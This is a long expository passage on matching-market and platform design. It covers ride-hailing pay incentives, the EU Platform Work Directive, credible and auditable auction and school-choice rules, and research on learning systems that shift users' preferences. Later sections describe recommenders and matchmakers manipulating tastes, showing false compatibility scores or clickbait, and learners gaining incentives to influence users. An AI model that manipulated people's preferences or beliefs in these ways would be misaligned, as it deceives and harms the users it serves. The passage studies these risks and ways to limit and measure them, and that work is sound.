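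Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that multiplying pay by a constant works well when conditions never change, but can fail when surges come and go, because drivers may gain by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips just before one. Their exact solution pays more per minute for short surge trips than for long ones. Uber approximates it by adding a fixed sum, though a badly chosen sum can still make medium-length trips worth refusing. In data from RideAustin, another ride-hailing service, adding a fixed sum also appeared to value trips more accurately than multiplying pay.

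Ma and colleagues deal with differences between places as well as times. In one of their examples, a Super Bowl game will end in ten minutes. A pricing rule based only on current demand sends a driver away from the stadium on a cheap trip, which leaves the driver at most 5 better off after costs. A driver who ignores the instruction and waits for the crowd can earn 50, which is 25 after costs. To match that 25, the early trip would have to pay at least 40. The passenger would pay no more than 20, so the driver is better off waiting.

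Their method plans all trips over a period and sets a price for each combination of origin, destination and starting time. It chooses the plan that maximises the value of rides to passengers minus the costs to drivers, and makes a new plan whenever a driver doesn't follow the current one. At every stage, a driver does best to follow the instructions as long as the other drivers do. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method with the same economic properties can make following the instructions a driver's best choice regardless of what other drivers do.

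Like Lyft's, the calculation accounts for what a driver gives up by leaving a place. Lyft's dispatcher uses that future value to choose which driver takes a trip, while Ma and colleagues build it into the price. A driver sent to a quiet suburb would therefore receive some compensation for the poor prospects there.

Both designs assume that drivers' preferences are fixed. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, drivers maximise their average hourly earnings and leave if those earnings fall below what other work would pay. In Ma and colleagues' model, all drivers face the same costs and don't care where they end up or who they carry. If a company persuaded drivers who would leave if they earned less than $25 an hour that their time was worth only $20, it could cut their pay by a fifth and accepting every trip would still be their best choice.

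The designs also depend on the operator telling the truth. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, drivers know how often requests arrive and how surges start and end. Ma and colleagues assume the platform and drivers have full information about supply and demand. By giving drivers false information, a company could get the same compliance without paying for it. If the app convinced Nadia that the surge was about to end, she would accept the short trip even with the 1.6 multiplier. A driver who didn't know the game was nearly over would leave the stadium for a trip worth 5.

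### What European platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives drivers a right to some of this information. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans, and several had laws that already met some of the requirements. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

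The directive is best known for presuming that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also protect those who are genuinely self-employed. They cover automated decisions about access to work and about earnings, including the pay for individual trips. A platform has to tell workers:

- which kinds of decision its systems make or support
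- which kinds of data and which main parameters those systems use, how much each parameter matters, and how the worker's own data and behaviour affect the result
- the grounds on which it suspends accounts or refuses payment.

Workers must receive this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also demand an explanation of a particular decision, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

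Under these rules, platforms would have to answer some of the questions that British drivers put to Binns and colleagues. If refusing trips reduced a driver's later offers, a platform would probably have to disclose it, because the driver's behaviour would be affecting their access to work. The rules also ban platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, which should stop them from using signs of frustration to time a bonus. The ban would not obviously stop them from using the trips drivers have accepted before to predict which drivers will accept low pay.

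For systems that make decisions, the directive's list covers the inputs and their importance but does not expressly include the system's objective. A company could disclose that its bonus system considers a driver's recent hours and acceptance rate without saying whether it trained the system to fill tonight's trips or to increase the driver's hours over the next year. The directive also protects only the people who do the work, so it gives passengers no right to learn how a platform sets their fares, even though the platform may be trying to influence both passengers and drivers.

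## Rules that expose a matchmaker who departs from them

A company can announce one way of making matches and then use another. Laws such as the EU's Platform Work Directive make platforms describe their systems to workers, but a driver who reads the description can't easily tell whether the platform follows it. Strategy-proofness doesn't help, because it deals only with false statements by participants. Economists have asked which rules would let participants catch an operator who cheats. Some rules do this fairly well if participants see enough of the result, but none would expose a matchmaker that changed people's preferences and then followed its rule exactly.

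### How an auctioneer can cheat safely

The idea comes from auctions. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is strategy-proof, because bidding less than the item is worth to you can't lower your price but can lose you the item. Suppose Vera bids $100 and the next bid is $60. She should pay $60, but the auctioneer can claim that somebody else bid $99 and charge her that. Vera can't detect the lie because she never sees the other bids.

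Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a departure from the announced rule a safe deviation if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest auctioneer could have produced it if the other bidders had valued the item differently. A rule is credible if no safe deviation would earn the auctioneer more on average. They cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

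In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so inventing a rival bid of $99 would gain the auctioneer nothing. Vera would also notice if she had to pay more than she bid. But this auction isn't strategy-proof, since Vera should bid less than $100 and has to guess how much less.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer can speak to each bidder privately and invent rivals, but a bidder may quit if the price goes too high. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Vera is still bidding when her rival quits at $60, so her value is between $60 and $100. An honest auctioneer collects $60. An auctioneer who pretends that the rival is still bidding and asks Vera for $70 has a three in four chance of getting it, and so earns $52.50 on average.

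That protection depends on the auctioneer having set the most profitable minimum price, which is $50 here. If there were no minimum and the rival quit at $20, the auctioneer would earn $31.25 on average by pretending that the bidding had reached $50.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to maximise revenue can have any two of these properties but never all three ("static" means that everyone bids once, without learning anything about the other bids):

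| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

This version of the result assumes that only the winner pays, and that bidders' values are private, independent and equally uncertain. It also assumes that bidders know what minimum price an honest seller would set. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops that last assumption by letting the seller have private information about her cost of selling the item. In the paper's example, the first bidder has offered 1.67, and the seller then tells a second bidder that the minimum is 2. There is a 50% chance that he pays it, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder, so she earns 1.83 on average. Neither bidder can tell that she has cheated because, as far as they know, her costs could justify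 a minimum of 2.

First-price auctions therefore stop being credible, although ascending auctions still are. Announcing the minimum price publicly solves the problem. Matchmakers are often in the same position as this seller, because participants rarely know how much the company earns from each possible match.

An operator can also cheat by misreporting to one side what the other side said. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who asks a seller to name a price and is supposed to pass it on to the buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman quotes the buyer a higher price and keeps the difference. A seller who could see what the buyer paid would catch this. British drivers lost that check when Uber stopped showing them their passengers' fares.

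### An undetected departure from top trading cycles

Akbarpour and Li note that the operator could also be a school authority or the clearinghouse that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Möller (2026) applies the idea to such cases in *Transparent matching mechanisms*. In 2020, Boston's public schools wrongly rejected dozens of applicants to the city's most prestigious schools. The error came to light because a tutor noticed that a student's official admissions score didn't match the student's grades.

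Möller's authority assigns people to objects, such as school places. Each object ranks people by a priority score that everybody knows. The authority announces a strategy-proof rule *g*, collects people's rankings and publishes a matching μ. Participant *i* knows the rule, the scores, the whole matching and their own ranking *P*ᵢ, but not the rankings that others submitted. The matching has an innocent explanation for *i* if there is some set of rankings *P*′₋ᵢ for the other participants such that

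*g*(*P*ᵢ, *P*′₋ᵢ) = μ

A deviation is safe if every participant always has such an explanation, whatever the true rankings are. A rule is transparent if it has no safe deviations. Unlike credibility, transparency doesn't depend on what the operator wants, so it covers mistakes as well as fraud.

One rule that fails this test is top trading cycles, which lets people exchange their priorities:

1. Each school points to the person with the highest priority there, and each person points to their favourite school.
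2. Wherever the pointing forms a loop, everyone in the loop gets the school they are pointing to. A loop can consist of one person and one school that point to each other.
3. Those people and places leave, and the rest repeat the process.

The rule is strategy-proof. It is also efficient, meaning that no other assignment would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Suppose Ines has top priority at school X and Jonas has top priority at school Y, but Ines prefers Y and Jonas prefers X. The rule should give Ines Y and Jonas X. Instead, the authority gives Ines X and Jonas Y. Ines sees that Jonas has Y and assumes he wanted it, in which case he was entitled to it. Jonas likewise assumes that Ines wanted X. Both get their second choice, and they could discover that the authority broke the rule only by comparing their rankings.

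An authority might secretly depart from its announced rule to meet a quota it doesn't want to disclose. Möller proves that some departures can go undetected under every efficient and strategy-proof rule except sequential dictatorships. In these, people take turns choosing their favourite remaining option, and earlier choices can affect who goes next. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the order from the published matching and check that they received the best option available when their turn came.

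Deferred acceptance is no more transparent. It is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for the proposers, and Möller shows that it is transparent only when every school ranks applicants in the same order. Applicants then effectively choose in turn. So a strategy-proof rule that is stable or efficient can be fully transparent only if it is dictatorial.

### What deferred acceptance prevents

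Deferred acceptance also permits some undetected cheating, but much less. It too would give Ines and Jonas their first choices, and the authority could again give them their second choices without either noticing. That result is stable because each has top priority at the school they received. Möller proves that a deviation from deferred acceptance is safe exactly when it always produces a stable matching.

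- If a matching is unstable, somebody would rather have nothing than what they got, or wanted a place that is empty or went to a person with lower priority. Deferred acceptance never produces such a result, so the person who sees it knows that the authority has cheated.
- If a matching is stable, any participant can suppose that everybody else received their first choice. Deferred acceptance would then have produced this matching, because the others could not do better and people with higher priority would have filled every place the participant liked more.

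Participants can catch an unstable matching without seeing all of it if they know their own scores and assignments and the authority publishes each school's cutoff, the lowest score that gained admission. If a published cutoff is too high, someone who got in with a lower score will notice. If it is too low, it will be even more obvious to rejected applicants that they should have got in.

Möller reports that Hakimov and Raghavan (2023) show authorities can also make both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles verifiable by running them in stages. Each participant names one option at a time, and the authority gives out public cutoffs and private feedback as it goes. In general, neither the cutoffs nor the feedback is enough alone.

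The choice between stable matchings can still matter a lot to participants. In the earlier market of two men and two women with opposed rankings, an operator could announce that the men would propose and then let the women propose. Both men would get their second choice, and neither could prove anything was wrong. In 1995, critics accused the American doctors' clearinghouse of breaking its promise to use a rule that doctors couldn't gain from manipulating. An independent investigation by Roth and Peranson later confirmed this.

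If an operator could guarantee that it would use only strategy-proof rules, it would lose this freedom, because only one stable rule is strategy-proof for the proposers. Deferred acceptance would then be transparent, but top trading cycles still might not be. One published matching isn't enough to verify the guarantee, so somebody would have to inspect the software or test it on many sets of rankings.

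### When people see only their own match

Real authorities usually don't publish everyone's assignment. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, study what happens when students see only some of the assignments. They also define a safe deviation more narrowly than Möller, who counts any deviation that nobody can detect. Sirguiado and Xie also require that at least one student does better than under the honest outcome, because they have in mind officials who cheat to favour particular children.

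By that definition, deferred acceptance is credible when students know all the priorities and see the whole assignment. Any undetected departure must be stable, and deferred acceptance already gives each student the best place they could have in any stable matching. The authority therefore cannot favour one student without another noticing. The same isn't true of top trading cycles, as one of Sirguiado and Xie's examples shows. It involves three students and two schools with one place each:

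| | Highest priority | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| School X | Ines | Jonas | Kira |
| School Y | Jonas | Kira | Ines |

Ines prefers school Y to school X, Jonas will accept only X, and Kira will accept only Y. Under top trading cycles, Ines and Jonas trade priorities, so Ines gets Y, Jonas gets X and Kira gets nothing. To favour Kira, the authority gives her Y, gives Ines X and leaves Jonas without a place. Neither Ines nor Jonas can prove that the authority cheated, because for all Ines knows, Jonas didn't want either school, and Jonas could think that Ines wanted X.

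The ranking reverses when students see only their own assignment. Suppose Jonas would now accept Y as his second choice. Under deferred acceptance, Kira applies to Y and displaces Ines. Ines then displaces Jonas at X, and Jonas displaces Kira at Y. Ines ends up at X, Jonas at Y and Kira without a place. The authority could then swap Ines and Jonas so that both got their first choice. If Kira saw the whole assignment, she would know that Ines had taken a place at Y despite having lower priority than her. If she sees only her own rejection, she can suppose that the place went to Jonas, who has higher priority.

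Sirguiado and Xie prove that, with only this limited view, deferred acceptance has a safe deviation whenever top trading cycles has one, and sometimes when top trading cycles has none. The same holds for efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the variant that gives up some stability to get students better places. The Boston rule ranks below deferred acceptance regardless of how much students see.

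However, a less credible rule isn't always more harmful. The last deviation helped Ines and Jonas and left Kira no worse off. Top trading cycles would have made the same swap openly, so an authority using it would have had no reason to cheat. Sirguiado and Xie suggest that the two efficient rules may be preferable in practice because students usually see little beyond their own result. But they don't consider published cutoffs. If Kira knew the cutoff at Y, she could catch the swap without learning where anyone else had gone, and deferred acceptance would be credible again.

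The authority could still make the swap even if Ines and Jonas saw everything, as long as Kira saw only her own result. Many schools use lotteries to break ties. If students know only their own lottery number, deferred acceptance isn't credible even when everyone sees the whole assignment, because Kira can't tell whether Ines drew a better number. Sirguiado and Xie recommend disclosing enough about the lottery for students to check their results. They mention a 2015 case in which officials in Washington, D.C., let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery.

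Dating and labour platforms usually reveal even less. A dating app can't publish its whole assignment without revealing who is meeting whom, and a driver sees her own trips but not the trips the company offered other drivers. CoupLink users never submit a ranking, so they have no list to compare with the result.

The requirement that a deviation benefit a student also needs care in a two-sided market. School places have no interests, so it makes sense to consider only students. But a labour platform could announce that workers would propose and then give employers their best stable matching, perhaps because employers pay the fees. No worker would gain, so a test that required a benefit to workers would miss this deviation. Möller's definition would include it, so his is the safer test for a matchmaker with its own interests.

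### How many people have to compare notes

Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, calculate how many participants would have to pool their information to prove that an operator departed from its rule. A rule's auditability index is the smallest number *k* such that, for any departure, some group of at most *k* people can prove it this way. In their model of school choice, each person initially knows only their own ranking, priority scores and assignment.

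Under the Boston rule, the index is 2. A school admits applicants in order of how highly they ranked it and uses priority only to break ties. If the authority departs from this, someone will have missed a place they wanted while someone else got it without being entitled to it, and comparing their lists and scores is enough to prove the mistake. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller) shows that two people are also enough when applicants choose in a fixed order that everyone knows.

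Under deferred acceptance, the index is the total number of participants. Suppose 1,000 people should all get their first choice, but the authority swaps Ines and Jonas. As before, each has top priority at the school the other wants. Each also has the lowest priority at their own favourite. If 999 people compare notes, they still can't prove that anything is wrong:

- If Ines is the one missing, perhaps she wanted the school she got. The same applies to Jonas.
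- If Kira is missing, perhaps she first applied to Ines's favourite school and displaced Ines. Ines then displaced Jonas at his favourite, Jonas displaced Kira, and Kira went to the school she has now.

The index remains this high even if the authority publishes the whole assignment, all the submitted rankings and the cutoffs, as long as people's scores stay private.

This is consistent with Möller's finding that one person can expose an unstable matching, because the matching in this example is stable and the index measures the hardest case. Even without cutoffs, two people are enough to expose an unstable matching, one who wanted a place and another who got it with lower priority.

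An auditor who examines a random half of the records has about a one in four chance of seeing both records in any particular pair, so the audit has a reasonable chance of catching a departure that two people could prove. If proof requires everyone's information, even an audit of 99% of the records will fail.

Top trading cycles can also be hard to audit. If a loop of *n* people is possible, proving a departure sometimes requires at least *n* people. Grigoryan and Möller find that two bidders can expose any departure from a first-price auction, while exposing a departure from a second-price auction may require every bidder.

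Grigoryan and Möller rate the Boston rule much more highly than Sirguiado and Xie do. Grigoryan and Möller assume that participants can share private information, while Sirguiado and Xie assume that participants know everyone's priorities and judge the result on their own. The Boston rule is therefore easier to police when participants are likely to talk to one another, but deferred acceptance leaves the operator less room to cheat when they aren't.

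### When both sides' rankings are private

The school results require that participants can check one side's priorities and that only the other side can misreport. Because schools use published criteria, Kira knows that she outranks Ines. On a dating app, both sides' rankings are private, and a man usually doesn't know how any woman ranks him.

In the earlier four-person market, m1 and w1 rank each other first, as do m2 and w2, but the matchmaker would earn 8 more from pairing m1 with w2 and m2 with w1. It announces deferred acceptance with the men proposing, ignores the result and introduces the more profitable pairs. If each person knows only their own ranking, all four have an innocent explanation:

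- m1 can suppose that w1 preferred m2, who also proposed to her.
- m2 can suppose that w2 preferred m1, who also proposed to her.
- w1 can suppose that m1 proposed to w2 and never asked her.
- w2 can suppose that m2 proposed to w1 and never asked her.

Everyone gets their second choice and both original couples would rather be together, so the matching is about as unstable as it could be. If the women's rankings were public, m1 would know that w1 ranked him first and would catch the matchmaker immediately. When rankings are private, deferred acceptance no longer limits an undetected matchmaker to stable matchings.

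Two people, m1 and w1, could still expose the fraud by talking, since they would discover that they had ranked each other first. But the matchmaker decides who meets, and it has kept them apart.

Publishing everyone's rankings would solve this problem, but few people would join an app that did so. It could also change the rankings, because people in Antler's model find someone more attractive when that person ranks them highly. The published lists might not be honest either, since no stable rule makes honesty the best policy for both sides. An independent auditor could check the assignment against everyone's lists without publishing them, but participants would have to trust the auditor.

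### Altering the rankings before following the rule

Even a perfect audit of the assignment would miss a matchmaker that had influenced people's rankings beforehand. In the same four-person market, it could get the profitable pairs by persuading m1 and w2 to change their rankings and then running deferred acceptance honestly. All four people would have an innocent explanation for what they see, and this time it would be true, because the matchmaker did follow the algorithm.

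Möller acknowledges in a footnote that the model doesn't cover bribery that influences participants' private information. It doesn't cover persuasion either, because a safe deviation is a departure from the rule for a given set of rankings, and a matchmaker who changes the rankings and then follows the rule hasn't departed from it. Even a sequential dictatorship wouldn't protect participants, because someone persuaded to want a different partner would pick that partner when their turn came.

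Better auditing might even encourage persuasion. A matchmaker that can ignore the rankings unnoticed can earn the extra 8 without persuading anyone. If an auditor starts checking the assignment, persuading two people becomes the matchmaker's next best option.

The auction model comes closer to covering this kind of influence because it includes the operator's messages as well as the outcome. But it covers only messages that are part of the announced procedure, and it assumes that these messages don't change how much a bidder values the item. A false compatibility score would count as a departure only if the company had promised to calculate scores in a particular way.

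OkCupid's match percentage shows how such a promise could help. If a pair's true score was 30% before any deduction, at least one of them was no more than 30% satisfied, so the formula could not have given more than about 55% even if the other was completely satisfied. Anyone who knew the formula and could see all the relevant answers could therefore have seen that a score of 90% was false. Users can't check a score this way if it comes from a learned model that only the company can run.

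None of these papers describes a promise that would restrain a matchmaker from changing preferences. But their reasoning suggests that a binding one would have to cover the messages it sends, the scores it displays and the profiles it shows or hides, as well as the final assignment. For each of these, the company would need to state a rule and give somebody enough information to check it:

- An auditor could rerun the model on a sample of profiles to check the scores.
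- A dated record of messages, open to both people after a match, could show that the matchmaker had told Aya that Ken was keen before he had shown any interest.
- Participants can't check exposure themselves, because nobody can notice the absence of a profile they have never seen. An auditor would need the full record of whom the system considered and whom it showed.

This would make lies and hidden steering easier to catch. But a company could keep all these promises and still change what people want by using accurate scores, true messages and lists in the announced order.

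## Limits on the learner's objective and tests of its influence

A matchmaker can change what people want before it pairs them, and auditing how it forms pairs doesn't prevent this. Designers can limit the influence by training the system on an objective that doesn't reward changing preferences, or by capping how far it may change them. Both methods are incomplete and depend on a judgment about what people would otherwise have wanted. Outsiders can also measure how strongly a platform steers people, though this is harder in a two-sided market.

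### Why a short horizon isn't enough

A myopic learner has no reason to give up reward now for a change of taste that pays later. But a company can bring that reason back through the way it chooses between learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round a system cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round:

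| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, like showing someone a new type of option in the hope of changing their taste. A learner that considers only the current reward should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

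Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. After this change, the learners often cooperated. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favours cooperators even though no individual learner looks ahead. Learners also often cooperated when selection took place after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the previous round too and is now benefiting from that.

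A dating company could recreate this by accident. Suppose it trains every ranking model to maximise tomorrow's matches, but every three months it keeps whichever version has retained the most users. It could end up keeping a version that happened to make people less eager to settle down, although nothing in that version's training rewarded this.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the benefit of each investment. The dating company could rotate its models between cities. In the game, this mostly brought cooperation back to near its original level, but it didn't work in a simulated news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried swapping in the same simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It slowed the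 drift in users' interests at first, but eventually made the recommender more accurate, which led to more drift.

A short horizon can even encourage influence, because the system ignores the later harm to its own objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A myopic system keeps choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A matchmaking app that shows everyone a 90% compatibility score has the same problem. A longer horizon would reduce the system's incentive to show the false score, but it would also increase its incentive to change users' tastes slowly.

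### Cutting the path through people's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon and remove only the reward that a system earns by changing preferences. They start from a causal diagram, in which the system can have an incentive to control anything on a route from its actions to its reward. For a matchmaker rewarded for the number of matches, one route runs from its introductions to matches through what people want, and another runs through how busy each person is that week. Cutting the arrow from introductions to what people want closes only the first route.

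Introductions will still affect people's preferences in reality, so designers remove that effect only from the calculation that scores the system. Training scores each action as if preferences had developed as they would have under some default. The recommender described earlier could give up some reward now to shift a user's taste towards a new type of option. If the default is that tastes don't change, the new type keeps its original, lower value in every later round, so trying to shift the taste never raises the total score. The 2022 penalty on preference shifts only reduced the gain from trying, and over twelve rounds the recommender still scored higher by doing so.

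The system can still respond to preference changes that it didn't try to cause. If a friend leads the user to like the new type, the system can detect the change and start showing that type. It can also still plan for other goals, such as spreading out introductions so that nobody receives more messages than they can answer.

In the simulated news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that this approach slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because even random recommendations caused some. Removing the system's incentive to influence users is enough only if the influence it still has is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and describe it as hard to prove. Matching markets may not be stable in this sense, since both sides of a simulated platform can polarise under a fixed rule, which has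 no such incentive.

Designers would also have to ensure that the matchmaker's objective does not reward it for changing preferences on either side of the market. In the four-person market, where the matchmaker earns more if the two couples exchange partners, it can cause the exchange by persuading both people on the proposing side to change their preferences. Protecting only the other side's preferences would not prevent this.

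The calculation also requires an estimate of how preferences would have developed. Experiments alone can't supply this for effects more than one step ahead, so the company has to rely on assumptions. It can simulate a default system it trusts, use a rule for how tastes usually change, or assume that tastes stay the same. The first option did slightly better than the others in the news simulation. The last is the simplest, but it makes sense only where tastes change little.

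### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes capping the change. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time *t*, π the system's way of acting, and π₀ the baseline way of acting. The system's influence at time *t* is

Δₜ = *d*(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where E is the average over what might happen and *d* is a measure of distance. The proposal sets two limits:

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ *B*

Δₜ ≤ δ for every *t*

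The first is a budget for total influence over the whole period. The paper describes the second as a limit on the speed of change.

In the four-person market, let the distance be the number of people whose ranking differs from the baseline, and let δ be 1. The matchmaker then can't persuade m1 and w2 in the same round. But if the limit covers only new changes, the matchmaker can persuade m1 in the first round, when the original couples still form, and w2 in the second, after which the couples exchange partners. Limiting new changes delays the exchange by one round, so preventing it requires a limit on the total change from the baseline.

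The formula is stricter than a limit on the speed of change because it measures distance from the baseline rather than from the previous round. Two altered rankings in the second round therefore count as 2 and break the limit. A designer who wanted to allow gradual change would have to rewrite the formula and then rely on the budget.

The gradual scheme uses 1 unit of the budget in the first round and 2 in the second, so a budget of 2 would block it. However, the budget also counts how long a change lasts. One person whose ranking changes permanently uses 1 unit in every round and exceeds the budget in the third, even if they are happy with the change and it affects nobody else. If the app had helped Aya develop a lasting taste she was happy with, it would eventually have to change her back.

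The limit also has to cover both sides together, because allowing one altered ranking on each side would let the matchmaker persuade m1 and w2, which is enough to change the matching. Altering the rankings of m1 and w1 involves the same number of changes but leaves the matching the same, so the number of changes is a poor measure of their effect.

Because the formula uses averages, it can also miss some influence. Suppose the app tosses a coin and then makes Aya prefer partners either five years older or five years younger than before. Her average preference across the two outcomes is the same as before, so the formula records no influence. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by counting as influence any change in the probabilities of the ways her preferences might develop.

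*Constructive Alignment* separately requires that, on average, the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. This would rule out a false compatibility score, which might leave tastes unchanged and so use none of the budget.

### Whose preferences set the baseline?

These limits all require comparing people with how they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues use a system that takes no action as their baseline, but acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice. A matchmaker that takes no action introduces nobody, and even random introductions influence both sides.

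*Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing educational software's influence with that of a human tutor. A dating app might similarly be compared with a human matchmaker. But the paper concedes that comparing people's preferences with those they would have without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences reflect discrimination. If employers on a labour platform avoid applicants from certain groups, a tight limit on influence would protect that preference along with all the others.

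Even with an agreed baseline, a person's earlier and later preferences can disagree about the same outcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. They compare eight objectives that a system could have when preferences change, and find problems with all of them. Five differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

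| The system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It can gain by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | It can ignore any objection people had before it influenced them |
| Initial preferences | It can hold people to views they have since given up |
| Preferences they would have developed without it | It can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
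| One "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |

Satisfying initial preferences can require changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that measures success by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

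The other three objectives are more cautious. The first is myopic training, which has the weaknesses already described. The second satisfies people's current preferences but must let those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. The third, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

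ParetoUD would probably stop the app from steering Aya towards men over 40. Replying to one was worth −0.8 by her original preferences and 0.7 once she cared more about the kind of relationship he offered. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way, so the introduction is ruled out because it is worse than doing nothing by her original preferences. An app that used only her final preferences could score higher by making the introduction and persuading her to value it.

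In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constrained objective permits only inaction, and ParetoUD often does too. When an objective permits only inaction, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. They are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people help one another without first settling which of a person's preferences should count.

A user's preferences can also conflict at a single moment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but whose impulses determine how long they stay. Suppose one kind of content holds a user for ten minutes on average, and another kind that she values more holds her for four. If she always opens the second kind, she has to refuse the first more than 60% of the time before it produces less engagement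 than the second for a system that maximises engagement. Refusing leaves her worse off in the short term, so only users who look far enough ahead will do it.

In Shirali's model, users can steer the system much more easily if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. A button that takes some effort to use could also provide better evidence for choosing a baseline than ordinary logs do. Those logs record how long someone looked at a profile, which may reflect impulse more than the partner they want.

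### Measuring how far a platform can steer

Regulators could measure influence without first deciding how much is acceptable. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's power by how much it can change its participants. Let *z*(*u*) be some data about participant *u* under the current system, and *z*_f(*u*) the same data if the platform took action *f* instead. With *N* participants, performative power is

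*P* = max over *f* of (1/*N*) Σᵤ E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*)]

A platform's power can be measured as the largest average change in participants' behavior that any of its possible actions could cause. Suppose the most effective bonus a ride-hailing company could offer would change late-night work by four hours a week for half its drivers and not at all for the rest. The company's power would be two hours a week. Testing a weaker bonus would give a lower bound on that power.

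An investigator can measure performative power without knowing what the platform is trying to achieve or exactly which market it competes in. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the definition also applies to both sides of a two-sided market. In the simple model that Hardt and colleagues study, the ability to personalise decisions increases a monopolist's power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. They also prove that a company with little performative power gains little from steering people rather than just learning from existing data. But the result depends on the data chosen. If *z* records clicks, *P* measures power over choices, and low power over this week's clicks doesn't rule out a slow change in taste.

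Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power in online search. Over five months, they recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 volunteers using a browser extension that randomly rearranged or hid parts of Google and Bing results pages. On Google, swapping the first two results cut the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. When it was moved to third place, it lost more than half of its clicks. On searches that normally displayed shopping boxes, it lost 66% of its clicks when it appeared second on a page with ads and shopping boxes, compared with appearing first on a page without them.

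These effects on choice are large, and none requires a change in what the users wanted. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. However, the European Commission had found in British data that a two-place drop had a similar effect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that rearranging one search doesn't affect how people respond to another. That is reasonable when a website can serve any number of visitors, but a person on a dating app has limited time.

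### A test that covers both sides

Suppose 100 men each send two messages a week, and the women they write to have time to answer 100 messages in total. Each man gets one reply on average. The app then persuades 50 of the men to send four messages. The women now receive 300 messages and still answer 100, so these 50 men get 1.33 replies each and the others get 0.67. A researcher running an ordinary experiment, with the other 50 men as the control group, would conclude that the app had doubled a man's replies. But the persuaded men's extra replies all came from the control group, and if the app had persuaded all 100 men, each would still get one reply.

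Changes in taste can spread in the same way. If an app led half the men to prefer older women, those women might become more selective, which would also affect the men in the control group.

A better test would assign whole cities at random to four groups, using cities far enough apart that few people date across them. A learned system would choose the profiles shown to men, to women, to both or to neither, and a fixed rule would choose the rest. For any measure of taste, the extra effect of influencing both sides at once is

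(both − women only) − (men only − neither)

This matters because influencing one side may achieve nothing unless the matchmaker also influences the other, as when it has to persuade both m1 and w2. To measure how influence spreads, the company could keep a random tenth of users in every city on the fixed rule and compare them with users in the cities where neither side had the learned system.

Researchers should measure taste with a separate exercise rather than from the app's logs. Before the test begins, they could ask participants to choose among profiles with verified facts and no compatibility scores. After three months, the company would return every city to the same fixed rule, correct any false claims and clear saved lists. The researchers would then repeat the exercise with comparable profiles immediately, after another three months and after a year. A lasting difference would be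 consistent with a change in taste, although people may also have learned from the dates they went on.

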